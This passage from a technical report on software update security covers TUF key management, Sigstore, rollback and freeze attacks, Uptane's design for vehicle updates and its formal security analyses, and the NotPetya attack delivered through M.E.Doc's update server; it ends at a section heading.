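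Still, fuses are useful because an attacker can't replace the key stored in them. A TUF client keeps its root file in rewritable storage, so someone who can write to that storage can substitute their own root file. Threshold cryptography could let several people share control of a fused key without any change to the hardware, but a thief who obtained enough of the shares could use the key for as long as the device lasted.

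### Sigstore's key holders

Sigstore runs a TUF root in public. Its root file protects the keys of the authority that issues Sigstore's signing certificates and of the public log that records signatures. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) set out the plan for creating the file. Five key holders from different companies, industries and regions were each to generate a key during a live stream, using a hardware token, a small device designed to keep the key inside it. The public keys would go into a GitHub repository, where viewers could check them as they arrived, and all five holders would then sign the first root file. The audience makes it harder to slip in a false key unnoticed, and the signatures show that all five keys work.

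As of May 2024, Sigstore's repository described five root key holders, each with one YubiKey (a common brand of hardware token), and a default threshold of three for both root and targets. Sigstore's *Security model* says the holders come from various companies and academic institutions, which reduces the risk that one employer controls three keys. However, all five holders use YubiKeys, so a serious flaw in those devices could expose all five keys at once.

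The key holders also rely on shared signing tools. Two contributors proposed moving Sigstore's root signing to TUF-on-CI, a more polished system that, like the one it would replace, runs on GitHub. Kukkonen (2024) presented the rewritten process in *Rewriting Root Signing* at a Sigstore conference that November. Shared tools make each signing ceremony easier, but an attacker who altered them might be able to mislead every signer.

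Sigstore rotates its key holders, so it has to replace root keys routinely, and some client programs have had trouble with the changes. In one case, Sigstore announced it would publish a new root within a week. Its JavaScript, Python and Java clients had no known problems with the new file. People using version 1 of Cosign, its main signing tool, had to install a newer version, and the Rust client couldn't yet handle the new root because its TUF software didn't support the latest specification.

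## Proving that an update is current

The signatures on a file don't show whether the signers have since approved a newer version, no matter how many people signed it. Version 4.2 of the PDF reader was still authentic after the company released 4.3 to fix a security hole, but it was no longer current.

The Update Framework requires a client to use version numbers to reject any file older than one it has already seen. The client must also use expiry dates to recognise when something may be keeping newer files from it.

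Guix, a package manager that distributes its software through Git, blocks rollbacks but cannot determine whether a revision is the latest. A Guix client accepts a new revision only if it descends from the one already installed (Courtès 2022). If a mirror stopped copying new revisions in March, the client would receive a valid history that ends in March. Guix can only warn the user that a mirror "might be stale".

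### The order of checks

To release reader-4.3.exe, the company publishes targets.json version 8, snapshot.json version 13 and timestamp.json version 341. Consider a client that still has versions 7, 12 and 340. It first records the time, so that no file can expire halfway through a slow update. The Update Framework's specification then sets this order:

1. The client brings root.json up to date, one version at a time, and checks the last one's expiry date. Root comes first because it may replace keys that the later steps rely on.
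2. It downloads timestamp.json and checks the signature. The version number must be higher than 340, and the snapshot version listed inside must be at least 12. Both rules stop rollback attacks. If the expiry date has passed, the client reports a possible freeze attack.
3. It downloads snapshot.json and compares its hash with any hash in timestamp.json, which stops an attacker from pairing today's timestamp with some other snapshot (a mix-and-match attack). After checking the signature and version number, it compares the new list with its stored one. No targets file may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared. Otherwise an attacker could drop a file from the list, wait for clients to forget its version number, and then bring back an old copy. The expiry date limits a freeze by someone who has stolen the timestamp key.
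4. It downloads targets.json, whose version number, and hash if there is one, must match the snapshot. This again stops mix-and-match attacks. The client checks the signatures, and then the expiry date, which limits a freeze by someone who has both the timestamp and snapshot keys.
5. It looks up reader-4.3.exe, following delegations if necessary, and downloads no more than the listed number of bytes, so an attacker can't fill the disk with endless data. The hash must match, which stops him from substituting another program.

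If a check fails, the client discards the file and stops, but it should still be able to update later.

In the second step, as described in the April 2024 specification, the client compares version numbers before it checks the expiry date. If the new timestamp has the same number as the stored one, the client discards it and ends the update without reporting an error, because a matching number normally means that nothing has changed. An attacker who keeps repeating timestamp 340 produces the same result, even after the file has expired, so a client built from the numbered steps alone might never notice this simplest kind of freeze. The specification also forbids clients to trust any expired file, so a careful programmer will check the stored timestamp's expiry date as well.

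The client also has to run these checks often enough. An issue filed with Sigstore described a client library that fetched new metadata only when a user forced it to or its stored timestamp had expired. In a separate Sigstore discussion, a contributor acknowledged that if the project replaced a stolen key, a client with a stored timestamp wouldn't find out until that timestamp expired. Such a client can stay out of date for the timestamp's whole lifetime even if no attacker interferes.

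### How long a freeze can last

Suppose the company's timestamp is valid for 1 day, its snapshot for 7 days, its targets file for 90 days and its root file for 365 days. An attacker who controls a client's connection wants to keep the client from learning about version 4.3. He can pass on genuine files until the day of the release, then begin the freeze with the last files the company signed before the release.

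An attacker with no signing key can only replay the last timestamp from before the release. That timestamp expires within a day, and the client then reports a problem.

An attacker who has the timestamp key can keep presenting the old snapshot as current until it expires, which here takes at most 7 days. An attacker who also has the snapshot key can keep presenting the old targets.json as current until that file expires.

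| Keys the attacker has | File that ends the freeze | Longest freeze |
|---|---|---|
| None | timestamp.json | 1 day |
| Timestamp | snapshot.json | 7 days |
| Timestamp and snapshot | targets.json | 90 days |

These are upper limits. A freeze ends when the first file that the attacker can't renew expires, so its length depends on how much of that file's lifetime is left. If the company last signed targets.json 60 days before the release, the third freeze lasts 30 days. If the client's root file expires in five days, and the attacker withholds the new one because it revokes his stolen keys, the second and third freezes both end after five days.

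Giving each role's metadata a different lifetime helps only if the roles have different keys. For PyPI, PEP 458 by Kuppusamy and colleagues recommends that the timestamp, the snapshot and the lists of packages expire after one day, and root and targets after one year. But it suggests signing all three short-lived kinds with one online key. A thief with that key can renew all of them, so the one-day lifetimes limit only an attacker who doesn't have it.

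Other operators let timestamps last longer. On 9 June 2026, a Thomson Reuters (2026) status page showed that the timestamp file in the company's TUF repository would expire in seven days, the snapshot file in nine, and the targets and root files in almost a year. An example in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* sets the timestamp to expire after 10 days. With these settings, an attacker without any key could freeze clients for about a week or more, compared with a day under PEP 458.

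The end of a freeze doesn't bring the client up to date. TUF reports the problem and leaves the response to the application. The PDF reader might show a warning, try another mirror or do nothing, and meanwhile the user can go on opening files with the vulnerable version. (Some proposals for AI chips would have the chip stop working instead.)

### Clients with no history

A client can detect a rollback only if it has stored metadata newer than what it receives. A newly installed client has no stored timestamp or snapshot to compare with the files it receives, so expiry dates are its main protection.

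This makes little difference against an attacker without keys, who can offer a new client only metadata that is less than a day old. It matters much more if the attacker has the timestamp and snapshot keys. Suppose the company released versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 over the past three months, and the targets file for 4.0 has not yet expired. The attacker can sign a snapshot that lists this file and give 4.0 to every new client. An existing client that has seen 4.2 will refuse the same snapshot, even though its signature is valid, because the version number of targets.json has gone down. The attacker can still keep that client from updating past 4.2.

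Package managers commonly refuse to replace an installed program with an older version, but this check doesn't protect first-time installations. Even long-time users of a public repository have never installed most of its software. If a user has never installed Django and the client has no record of its version, an intruder on the repository can supply an old release with known vulnerabilities. TUF therefore has the client record the version of every targets file in the repository, including those for programs the user has never installed.

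In *Mercury*, Kuppusamy and colleagues suggest shipping each new copy of the package manager with a recent snapshot along with the root file, so that it starts with some history. They also propose that administrators sign a copy of the snapshot with offline keys, perhaps once a month. A client would fetch this copy first and reject any online snapshot with lower version numbers. An intruder with the online keys could then undo at most about a month of releases. Docker and Flynn used Mercury but left this feature out because managing another set of offline keys seemed like too much work. There was also some concern that an administrator would forget to sign on time and users would mistake the missing signature for an attack.

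### The fast-forward attack

An attacker can also exploit the rule against accepting older versions. In a fast-forward attack, someone with a stolen key signs metadata with a very high version number, so the client rejects later genuine files as outdated.

Suppose an intruder on the company's server uses key G to sign timestamp.json version 2,000,000,000. Each client that checks for updates stores the file, because its signature is valid and its version number is higher than the last one. The company discovers the break-in, removes the intruder and publishes version 341. The clients reject it and report a rollback attack, because 341 is lower than 2,000,000,000. With the snapshot key, the intruder could block updates to any single program in the same way, by listing a huge version number for its targets file.

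Kuppusamy and colleagues consider this much less serious than a rollback, because it only blocks updates, which an intruder who controls the server can do anyway by not answering. Unlike a refusal to answer, however, the false number stays on every client that stored it even after the intruder loses control of the server.

The company might try to sign version 2,000,000,001. This fails if the intruder chose the largest number the client's software can store. Normal use would never reach such a number. According to PEP 458, an 8-byte counter that goes up once every millisecond would last almost 300 million years.

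TUF remedies this with the deletion step at the end of a root update. After the root key holders replace the timestamp and snapshot keys, clients delete their stored files for both roles and accept timestamp 341, signed with the new key.

After a client's history is deleted, an attacker still can't roll the client back to the old timestamps and snapshots, because they were signed with keys that the client no longer trusts. He could replay only files signed with the new keys, and all of those date from after the recovery. The root file can't be fast-forwarded, because each new version number must be exactly one higher than the last.

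Recovery therefore depends on enough root key holders signing a new root file to meet the threshold, and on that file reaching the clients. The operator also has to replace the right keys. If someone steals the targets keys and gets a very high version number for targets.json into the snapshot, replacing only the targets keys leaves that number in the clients' stored snapshots. PEP 458 tells PyPI's administrators to replace the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys together, even if they suspect that only one was stolen. They should also compare every listed file with the last snapshot they know to be good.

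### What rollback protection costs

When Kuppusamy and colleagues designed Mercury, a TUF client tracked every program's version by reading the files that developers had signed, so it had to download every new file, even for projects its user would never install. In Mercury, the repository lists all the version numbers in the snapshot, which it signs with an online key. The client downloads only the changes since its previous snapshot, checks that no version number has gone down, and fetches the developer's file only for the program its user needs.

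The researchers calculated the overhead from the same 2014 PyPI logs that *Diplomat* used, which record almost 70 million downloads by about 1.2 million users in a month. The percentages below give the size of the metadata for one user relative to the average package, which was 660 kilobytes.

| System | New user | User returning after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Package signatures only | 0.6 KB (0.1%) | 0.02 KB (0.003%) |
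| Mercury | 319 KB (48%) | 23 KB (3.5%) |
| Mercury with hashes | 2.4 MB (360%) | 156 KB (24%) |
| TUF before Mercury | 20 MB (3,092%) | 2.1 MB (320%) |

Package signatures alone add almost nothing to the size of a download, but they don't protect users from rollbacks of programs they haven't installed yet. After a fast-forward attack, a Mercury client would download 320 kilobytes to replace its snapshot, about as much as a new user downloads.

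Mercury saves this bandwidth by trusting the repository with version numbers and leaving out hashes. An attacker who steals the online key can hide releases that a client hasn't yet learned of, but can't roll the client back to versions older than those it saw on its last visit. Leaving out the hashes also removes their protection against stolen targets keys, and restoring them uses about seven times as much bandwidth. TUF has since incorporated Mercury.

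The measurements are twelve years old, and the overhead grows with the number of projects. The researchers projected that Mercury's first download would be larger than an average package once PyPI had about four times as many projects as in 2014. PEP 458 avoids this by sorting PyPI's files into 16,384 groups and listing one version number per group. In November 2019, when PyPI had about 2.3 million files, PEP 458 estimated that the metadata would add 5 to 9 percent to an average download for returning users and 69 percent for new ones.

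The hashes add very little data in a small repository. The PDF reader company's snapshot needs only one hash, and a channel carrying a few sets of rules for AI chips would need only a few.

### When the clock is wrong

Expiry dates work only if the client's clock is accurate. If the clock is 30 days slow, a timestamp with a one-day lifetime will look valid for 31 days, and an attacker without any keys can freeze the client for that long. If the clock is two days fast, every genuine timestamp looks expired on arrival, and the client refuses all updates even though nobody is attacking it.

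Very short lifetimes make fast clocks a bigger problem. If a timestamp expired after ten minutes, any client whose clock was more than ten minutes fast could never update. PEP 458 sets a lifetime of one day, partly to allow for clocks that are badly off.

An attacker may also be able to set a client's clock. Many computers get the time over the network, and someone who controls a client's connection can interfere with that traffic as well as with its updates. If he can keep turning the clock back to the day before version 4.3 came out, he can prolong the freeze indefinitely without stealing a key.

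In this situation, TUF's other checks still reject files without enough valid signatures, programs with the wrong hash, and versions older than those the client has recorded. A new client has no recorded versions, so if its clock is set back to 2023, it could accept a complete set of genuine files from that year, as long as its root file still lists the keys that signed them.

TUF does not guarantee that an update is current if the client's clock is wrong. Its specification leaves "support for bogus clocks" as an open question and notes that many users' clocks seem to be wrong. It says TUF may need a mode for devices whose clocks are expected to be wrong, but doesn't define one. Uptane provides for a separate source of time for a vehicle's computers.

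### When nobody renews the signature

With short lifetimes, an outage of the server that signs the company's timestamps also blocks updates. Once the last timestamp expires, every client stops accepting updates, including urgent security fixes. Clients can't tell the outage from a freeze attack, because in both cases they receive no current timestamp.

The time the company has for repairs depends on the timestamp file's lifetime and how often the company renews it. If it signs a one-day timestamp every six hours, the last one has at least 18 hours left when the server fails. Extending the lifetime to a week would allow more than six days for repairs, but it would also let an attacker without keys freeze clients for a week. Signing more often also adds repair time, but the total can't exceed the file's lifetime.

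Thomson Reuters' schedule starts renewing the timestamp file about six days before it expires, and the root and targets files 60 days before they expire. One person's key signs both of these long-lived files, so there are 60 days to find that person or a spare copy of the key.

Requests for software can fail when certificates expire without being renewed, as happened with Docker Content Trust. This optional check on the packaged applications that users download from Docker's repository was built on TUF and a companion project called Notary. In July 2025, Docker announced that it was retiring the check for its official packages, and that the oldest signing certificates for them would begin to expire on 8 August. Docker's documentation noted that a client which had stored one of these certificates would not refresh it. By late September, the Notary service was producing "failures in most cases",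 according to *trust*, a change to Docker's command-line program (van Stijn, 2025). With the check switched on, even a request for Docker's "hello-world" test package ended in an error about missing valid certificates.

Docker was abandoning the system when this happened, and the expired items were certificates for signing keys, not TUF's timestamp files. Still, this was the kind of failure that critics of expiry dates expect, because users who had asked for more security could no longer download genuine software. Few people noticed, since fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads used the check and anyone affected could still get the package by switching it off. Docker later announced that it was shutting down Content Trust and its Notary service.

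## Uptane's two repositories

In the PDF reader example, every computer that checks for updates gets the same answer, so the company can sign that answer once. But a car manufacturer has to tell each car which software to install, because two cars of the same model may contain different parts. Uptane keeps TUF's four roles and their metadata files but adds a second repository for these individual instructions.

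### What cars add to the problem

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run everything from the engine to the windscreen wipers. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) compares updating ECUs with updating a smartphone. A failed app update barely affects a phone's other apps, but ECUs depend on each other, so a failed update may leave a car undrivable. ECUs also differ widely in memory and computing power. While a phone is usually on and connected, a car may spend the working week in an underground garage without reception.

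The Uptane standard adds that some ECUs have too little processing power for public-key signatures, or too little storage to undo a bad installation. Some can reach the internet only through another ECU. A car that has been offline for months may have missed a change of signing keys.

Faulty software in a car can also injure people. Volvo recalled 59,000 cars because a fault could shut down the engine and electrics while the car was moving, according to Halder and colleagues. Attackers can cause similar failures. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway.

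The networks that connect a car's ECUs have no built-in security, as Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. An attacker who controls one ECU can block messages or send false ones that appear to come from another ECU, and thieves have stolen cars by injecting such messages. Figge (2026) considers the compromise of a vehicle component inevitable.

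### Why one repository isn't enough

A manufacturer with a single TUF repository would face the same choice as PyPI between offline and online keys. People with offline keys can't sign a separate list of what to install each time one of a million cars checks for updates. A server with online keys could sign these lists automatically, but an intruder on that server could sign malware for every car.

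Uptane avoids this choice by using two repositories. The Image repository lists every approved image (the software file an ECU installs), and people sign this list with offline keys. The Director repository tells each car which of those images to install, and a server signs these instructions automatically. In the full version of Uptane's checks, an ECU installs an image only if both repositories list it.

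The table shows how the two differ. The thresholds are examples from Uptane's deployment guidance, which accompanies the standard.

| | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | All approved images | The images one car should install now |
| Targets keys | Offline | Online |
| Targets threshold | 3 of 4 | 1 key |
| Root threshold | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
| New metadata | Every two weeks or every month | Whenever a car asks |
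| Delegation to suppliers | Yes | No |

The Director needs only one targets key because an intruder on its server could use every key stored there. That key can be online, despite TUF's restriction on online keys, because the Image repository must also approve the file.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a supplier fixes a fault in the software for an SUV's brake controller. The cars run `brake-5.img`, and the replacement is `brake-6.img`. The manufacturer has delegated the signing of brake software to the supplier, which signs the new image's metadata with its own offline keys.

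The manufacturer confirms the file's hash with the supplier through a separate channel, such as a video call, and adds the image to the Image repository. It also records in the Director's inventory database which other images the new one needs or conflicts with. It tries the update on a few test cars before offering it to the rest. When an ordinary car next checks for updates, the following happens:

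1. Each ECU signs a report that gives its serial number, the name, size and hash of its installed image, any attack it has detected, and the latest time it could verify. The report also contains a counter or random number that changes with every update cycle. One ECU, the Primary, collects the reports from the others, which Uptane calls Secondaries. It adds the vehicle's identification number, signs the whole bundle and sends it to the Director.
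2. The Director looks up the car in its inventory database. It should check the signatures, confirm that every ECU on record has reported, and drop any report whose counter it has seen before. It then works out which images the car needs and signs new metadata, which assigns `brake-6.img` to the brake controller by serial number.
3. The Primary gets the current time and checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, much as a TUF client would. It also checks that the targets file contains no delegations, lists no ECU twice and lists only ECUs that are in this car. If there is nothing new to install, it can stop here.
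4. The Primary checks the same four files from the Image repository and follows the delegation to the supplier's entry for `brake-6.img`. The name, size and hash must match those in the Director's file.
5. The Primary downloads the image, checks its hash, and sends the time, the metadata and the image to the brake controller. If the controller has no room to store a second image, it first checks the metadata, then asks for the image and writes it over the old one.
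6. The brake controller makes its own checks on the metadata and the image. These ensure that the image suits its hardware and that its hash is correct.
7. The controller installs the image, preferably while the car is parked, and signs a new report. If a check fails, it skips the installation and reports the failure instead.

The Director receives the new report at the next update check. The manufacturer can look through past reports for unusual installation patterns, which may reveal an attack. This doesn't always work, because an attacker who has an ECU's key can sign false reports.

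An ECU may have a public and private key pair, or it may share one secret key with the manufacturer. A shared key is faster, but an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's key server gets the secret keys for every car, and the manufacturer may have to replace them all. The guidance suggests keeping shared keys on an isolated server that can only check reports and encrypt images.

### Where the time comes from

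ECUs often lack accurate clocks, and expiry dates don't work without them. Uptane therefore requires every ECU to have a secure way to learn the time and a recent time stored at manufacture or installation. The manufacturer can choose the time source, but the Uptane guidance recommends the Network Time Protocol with its security extension and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. A Secondary without a secure clock gets the time from its Primary.

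An attacker who steals the time source's signing key can block updates by sending a date far in the future, or prolong a freeze by sending an old one. However, an ECU won't accept a time earlier than one it has already seen signed with the same key. To recover, the manufacturer puts a new time key in the Director's root file. The ECUs then reset their clocks to a minimum value and get the correct time in the next update cycle. TUF clients similarly delete their stored timestamps after a fast-forward attack.

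Storing the time also wears out memory. Some ECUs use memory that lasts for about 10,000 writes, so writing the time to the same place every day would wear it out in about 27 years. Under the guidance, ECUs therefore needn't refresh the time between update checks.

### Full and partial verification

Full verification means checking all four metadata files from both repositories and comparing the two targets files. Every Primary must do it, and Secondaries should do it if they can. A weaker Secondary may use partial verification, which checks only the time and one metadata file, the Director's targets file. This takes one signature check and one hash calculation per installation.

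Suppose an attacker steals the Director's online keys, writes their own brake software, and signs a targets file that assigns it to the brake controller. A controller that does full verification rejects the software because the Image repository doesn't list it, but one that does partial verification accepts the software because it checks only the Director's signature.

The thief still has to deliver his file to the controller. The Primary uses full verification and won't pass the file on, so he needs another way to send messages on the car's internal network, such as the diagnostic port or another ECU that he has hacked. Partial verification therefore gives reasonable protection against a thief who can't access that network, but very little against one who can.

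Partial verification also makes stolen keys harder to replace. The minimum checks don't include root files, so the ECU can't securely verify that the Director has a new key. The manufacturer has to install a new image that contains the new root file. The standard allows a partial-verification ECU to check the Director's root file too, which solves this problem if the ECU is powerful enough.

### What an attacker gains from each repository

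Uptane assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, along with any keys stored there, but not both repositories. The table also covers theft of the Image repository's offline keys and a break-in at both repositories.

| What the attacker controls | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director, with its online keys | Can block updates or choose harmful combinations of approved images | Can install any software if he can also send messages inside the car |
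| Image repository, with its offline keys | Can block updates, but can't install an image the Director hasn't chosen | Same |
| Both, with their keys | Can install any software | Can install any software |

An intruder with the Director's online keys can keep telling a car that it needs no updates until the Director's root file expires, which can take about a year with the lifetime the guidance suggests. The intruder can also delay the replacement of the Image repository's root keys, because a car normally checks for a new Image root file only when the Director lists something to install. A manufacturer that wants to replace those keys quickly may therefore have to send a dummy update that changes only a version number.

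A thief with the Image repository's keys can approve his own brake software, but its hash won't match the one in the Director's instructions. Yet according to the guidance, a compromise of the Image repository is much more serious than one of the Director, and lets attackers install arbitrary software. This seems to contradict the matching rule, but it could happen, for example, if the manufacturer doesn't know about the theft and copies the altered image's hash into the Director's database.

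Recovery is expensive in either case. After a break-in at the Director, the holders of its root keys can replace the online keys, but the guidance still recommends considering a manual update of every car, perhaps at a dealership, so that mechanics can inspect the cars and replace the software on all their ECUs. If a supplier's key is stolen, only cars with that supplier's software need the manual update. Without trusted hardware in the car, the manufacturer can't easily be sure that a remote update has cleaned a compromised ECU.

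The Uptane standard doesn't cover malware that gets into an image before signing, or physical attacks such as tampering with an ECU outside the vehicle.

### Genuine images that don't work together

Suppose `brake-6.img` works only with version 4 or later of the stability controller's software. An uncompromised Director would update both ECUs. An attacker who has stolen the Director's keys can assign `brake-6.img` to a car and leave its stability controller on version 3. Both images are genuine and every signature is valid, but the brakes may fail. This is a mix-and-match attack. Uptane doesn't stop it by default because only the Director checks which images work together.

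The manufacturer can reduce this risk by listing dependencies and conflicts in the Image repository's metadata. The Primary and any Secondaries that perform full verification can then check the Director's choice against the list. Finding a compatible set of images can take a lot of computing power, but checking a set the Director has already chosen takes much less.

An attacker without keys may be able to achieve a similar result by letting one image through and blocking the other, because Uptane doesn't guarantee that a car installs either all of the images in an update or none. But the Director can avoid making matters worse. Suppose it has sent version 2 of both the steering and brake software and has received no report since. The car may still have version 1 of the steering software. If that version conflicts with version 3 of the brake software, the Director should wait for a new report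 before sending version 3.

A thief with the Director's keys might also assign an image to the wrong type of ECU. The serial numbers appear only in the Director's metadata, so they don't prevent this. The guidance advises manufacturers to include a hardware type in the Image repository's metadata, which the thief can't change.

### Rollback by a compromised Director

An approved image may later prove unsafe. Suppose `brake-4.img` has a known security flaw, but the Image repository still lists it. An attacker who has stolen the Director's keys can sign new metadata that assigns this old image to a car. The version numbers on the metadata files increase as usual, so the metadata passes TUF's rollback checks.

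The guidance's main defence is a release counter, a number attached to each image that the supplier raises with every release. An ECU rejects an image if its counter is lower than the last installed image's. The counter appears in the metadata of both repositories and must match, so the thief can't raise it for `brake-4.img` without the Image repository's offline keys. This protection requires full verification, because an ECU with partial verification relies on the counter in the Director's file, which the thief can write.

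The standard recommends the release counter but doesn't require it. The counter makes legitimate rollbacks harder. If `brake-6.img` turns out to be unreliable, the manufacturer can return to `brake-5.img` only after people with offline keys have signed it again with a higher counter. The manufacturer could avoid this work by giving every image the same counter, but the guidance says not to, because a thief with the Director's keys could then install any old image that is still approved.

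The guidance also suggests removing old images from the Image repository's list, but this causes problems for a car that must install an intermediate version before the latest one. A third suggestion is to give the Image repository's targets files shorter lifetimes so that old approvals expire sooner, but the holders of the offline keys then have to sign more often.

### Formal analyses

Several groups have tested Uptane's design with mathematical models. *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems* (Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation for describing how separate programs exchange messages. According to Lorch and colleagues, this and similar work left out attackers inside the vehicle and found no new vulnerabilities.

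Lorch and colleagues modelled Uptane 2.1 with one Primary and two Secondaries, and focused on Secondaries that use partial verification. They defined eight security properties, such as "ECUs never verify adversary-authored software". They tested the properties under nine sets of assumptions about the attacker, ranging from no attacker to one who is inside the car and has the keys to both repositories. One set covered an attack on the software supply chain.

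The researchers used a tool called Tamarin to determine which messages an attacker could forge and which he could only record and replay. They gave those abilities to the attacker in their model, then used a second tool, Kind 2, to search for a sequence of events that would violate one of the properties. They also considered four protections that manufacturers might leave out. Testing every combination separately would have taken 9 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,152 runs, but Kind 2 can itself determine which missing protections make an attack possible, which reduced the number to 72. The tools reached an answer in 69 of these.

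In one result that supports Uptane's design, an attacker without keys can't install his own software, even if he controls the messages inside the car. If he also has the Director's keys, he can install anything on a Secondary that uses partial verification, which matches the warning in the guidance.

The researchers report six new vulnerabilities. Three are known types of attack that require fewer stolen keys than earlier researchers had assumed. The other three are new attacks.

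Two of the new attacks involve the reports that cars send to the Director. In the first, an attacker intercepts a car's report and delivers it later. The report passes the Director's check for reused counters because it never arrived the first time. The Director may then choose the wrong images because its information about the car is outdated. In the second, an attacker inside the car holds back a single Secondary's report, and the Primary later signs it as part of a new bundle.

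The third new attack is a rollback that requires no stolen keys. It works only if the manufacturer leaves out release counters and fails to raise the version numbers on its metadata files.

Lorch and colleagues also found a way to freeze a car without compromising any keys. The attacker replays old metadata and blocks the messages that update an ECU's clock. The clock stays where it was, so the old metadata never seems to expire. The standard is unclear about what an ECU should do when no valid time arrives. The guidance says in one place that the Primary should continue with the old time, but in another that all ECUs should stop the update.

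Uptane's maintainers accepted the findings. Lorch and colleagues report that version 2.1 of the standard dealt with both report attacks. A public issue about the freeze attack was still open when their paper appeared. The Director could detect a delayed report by checking the time stated in it, but according to the changelog for version 2.1.0, this check went from a requirement to a recommendation, so the fix may not reach every car.

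The researchers' model left out delegations, and they couldn't try the attacks on working software because they knew of no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane. The paper's text gives 14 cases in which they proved an attack impossible, but its table of results marks 25.

### Who uses Uptane

Uptane is a published standard with no official software. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2019 and version 2.1.0 in June 2023. Lorch and colleagues still described 2.1 as the newest in autumn 2024. Manufacturers can write their own implementation, start from open-source projects such as aktualizr, or buy a product. The Uptane guidance lists HERE Technologies and Airbiquity as vendors.

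Kirk and colleagues call Uptane the de facto security system for over-the-air vehicle updates. It is less clear how many cars have its full protection. Lorch and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers were adding Uptane to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and others. But that implementation left out core parts of the standard, including some of the metadata checks, so manufacturers using the operating system don't necessarily have Uptane's protection.

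Slind Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) analysed one of Uptane's competitors, UniSUF, a design introduced in 2021 to fit into manufacturers' existing systems.

### Fleet owners and governments

The manufacturer normally runs both repositories, but the guidance describes two arrangements for a fleet owner, such as a rental company or an army, that wants control over its cars' updates. In the first, the fleet owner runs the only Director and the manufacturer keeps the Image repository. The owner decides which approved images its cars install, but an attacker who breaks into the Director can carry out mix-and-match attacks.

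In the second arrangement, the manufacturer and the fleet owner each run a Director, and an ECU with full verification installs an image only if both Directors and the Image repository list it. An intruder who controls only one Director therefore can't choose a harmful combination of images. However, either party can block an update by declining to list it, and a Secondary with partial verification may be able to check only one Director.

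The guidance says governments might also want to send updates directly to cars, such as new traffic rules when a car crosses a border or a change of route during a flood. It says this would probably require extra repositories or a different way of managing keys, but leaves open whether a government agency would use one central server or have each manufacturer run a second Director on its behalf. A Director for AI chips would raise the same question.

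The guidance also leaves open what should happen when an agency overrides a moving car. The driver might have time to pull over, the car might slow to below 25 miles per hour, or it might stop wherever it is. Uptane's maintainers say they aren't ready to answer these questions and will wait for two other standards groups that are working on government updates.

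## Attacks on update servers and stolen keys

Lorch and colleagues chose what their imagined attackers could do. Real attackers have also broken into update servers and stolen signing keys, and investigators have published enough about some of these attacks to work out how TUF or Uptane would have performed. The products involved used neither framework, so each assessment is hypothetical and depends on where the company would have kept its keys.

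### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware now known as NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and soon spread abroad. It demanded a ransom, but paying probably wouldn't have recovered the files. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, attributes NotPetya to the Russian military. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), from a US program on industrial cybersecurity, puts the damage at about $10 billion in at least 65 countries.

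The malware arrived through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to deal with the tax system. According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it. Cisco sent investigators to the program's maker, which gave them its log files and code.

The attackers had prepared for more than two months. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) found that M.E.Doc's ordinary updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June had given customers a module containing a backdoor. Every two minutes the backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's update server at the address the program normally used to check for new versions, so its traffic looked like routine update checks to anyone watching the network. It sent the official identification numbers of the companies whose accounts were on the machine, which let the attackers know whose computer they had reached.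 The server's reply could contain commands, including one to install and run a program.

On the morning of 27 June, someone logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen credentials and, after one failed attempt, took full control of it. (The server also ran an old file-transfer program with publicly known flaws, according to *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread*.) The intruder changed the web server's settings to pass all update traffic to a rented machine. Thousands of connection errors in the log date this to between 9:11 and 12:31 UTC. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. At 12:33 the intruder restored the original settings, and that evening someone wiped the rented machine.

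NotPetya then spread inside each company's network using stolen Windows passwords and two Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed in March, so a company could lose computers that had never run M.E.Doc.

### What M.E.Doc's clients checked

It is unclear whether M.E.Doc signed its updates. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says that the attackers seem to have compromised the signing keys for updates, which implies that the updates were signed. But ESET and Cisco Talos, which examined the software, mention neither a signature check nor a stolen key, and the attack they describe did not require such a key.

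The backdoor's own commands had almost no protection. It decrypted them with a fixed key, the numbers 0 to 23 in order, so anyone who had found the backdoor and could impersonate the update server could have sent it commands.

It is also unclear how far into the company's systems the attackers got. ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have built the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code. But the module was written in .NET, a Microsoft programming framework whose compiled files are fairly easy to turn back into readable code. ESET used a tool that does this to compare the clean and altered versions, and the attackers could perhaps have used one to read the code from any customer's copy.

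The sequence of updates suggests that the attackers did not control M.E.Doc's builds. Of the 14 updates released from 14 April to 22 June, 11 didn't contain the backdoor. If the attackers had changed the company's source code, later versions would normally have kept the change. An update without the backdoor on 17 May seems to have surprised them. They sent out a different piece of ransomware the next day, but it infected few machines. ESET suggests this was because most customers had already replaced the backdoored module. Cisco Talos also found that the update server had passed traffic to an outside machine on 22 June, the day of the third backdoored update, though the logs for April and May no longer existed. The attackers may have swapped the file on its way to customers.

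CISA, however, says the attackers had compromised M.E.Doc's development environment by 14 April. That is the date of the first backdoored update, so CISA may have inferred the break-in from the update. Still, Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had access to much of the company's network, and nobody has ruled out that they could alter code before its release.

### Two verdicts on NotPetya

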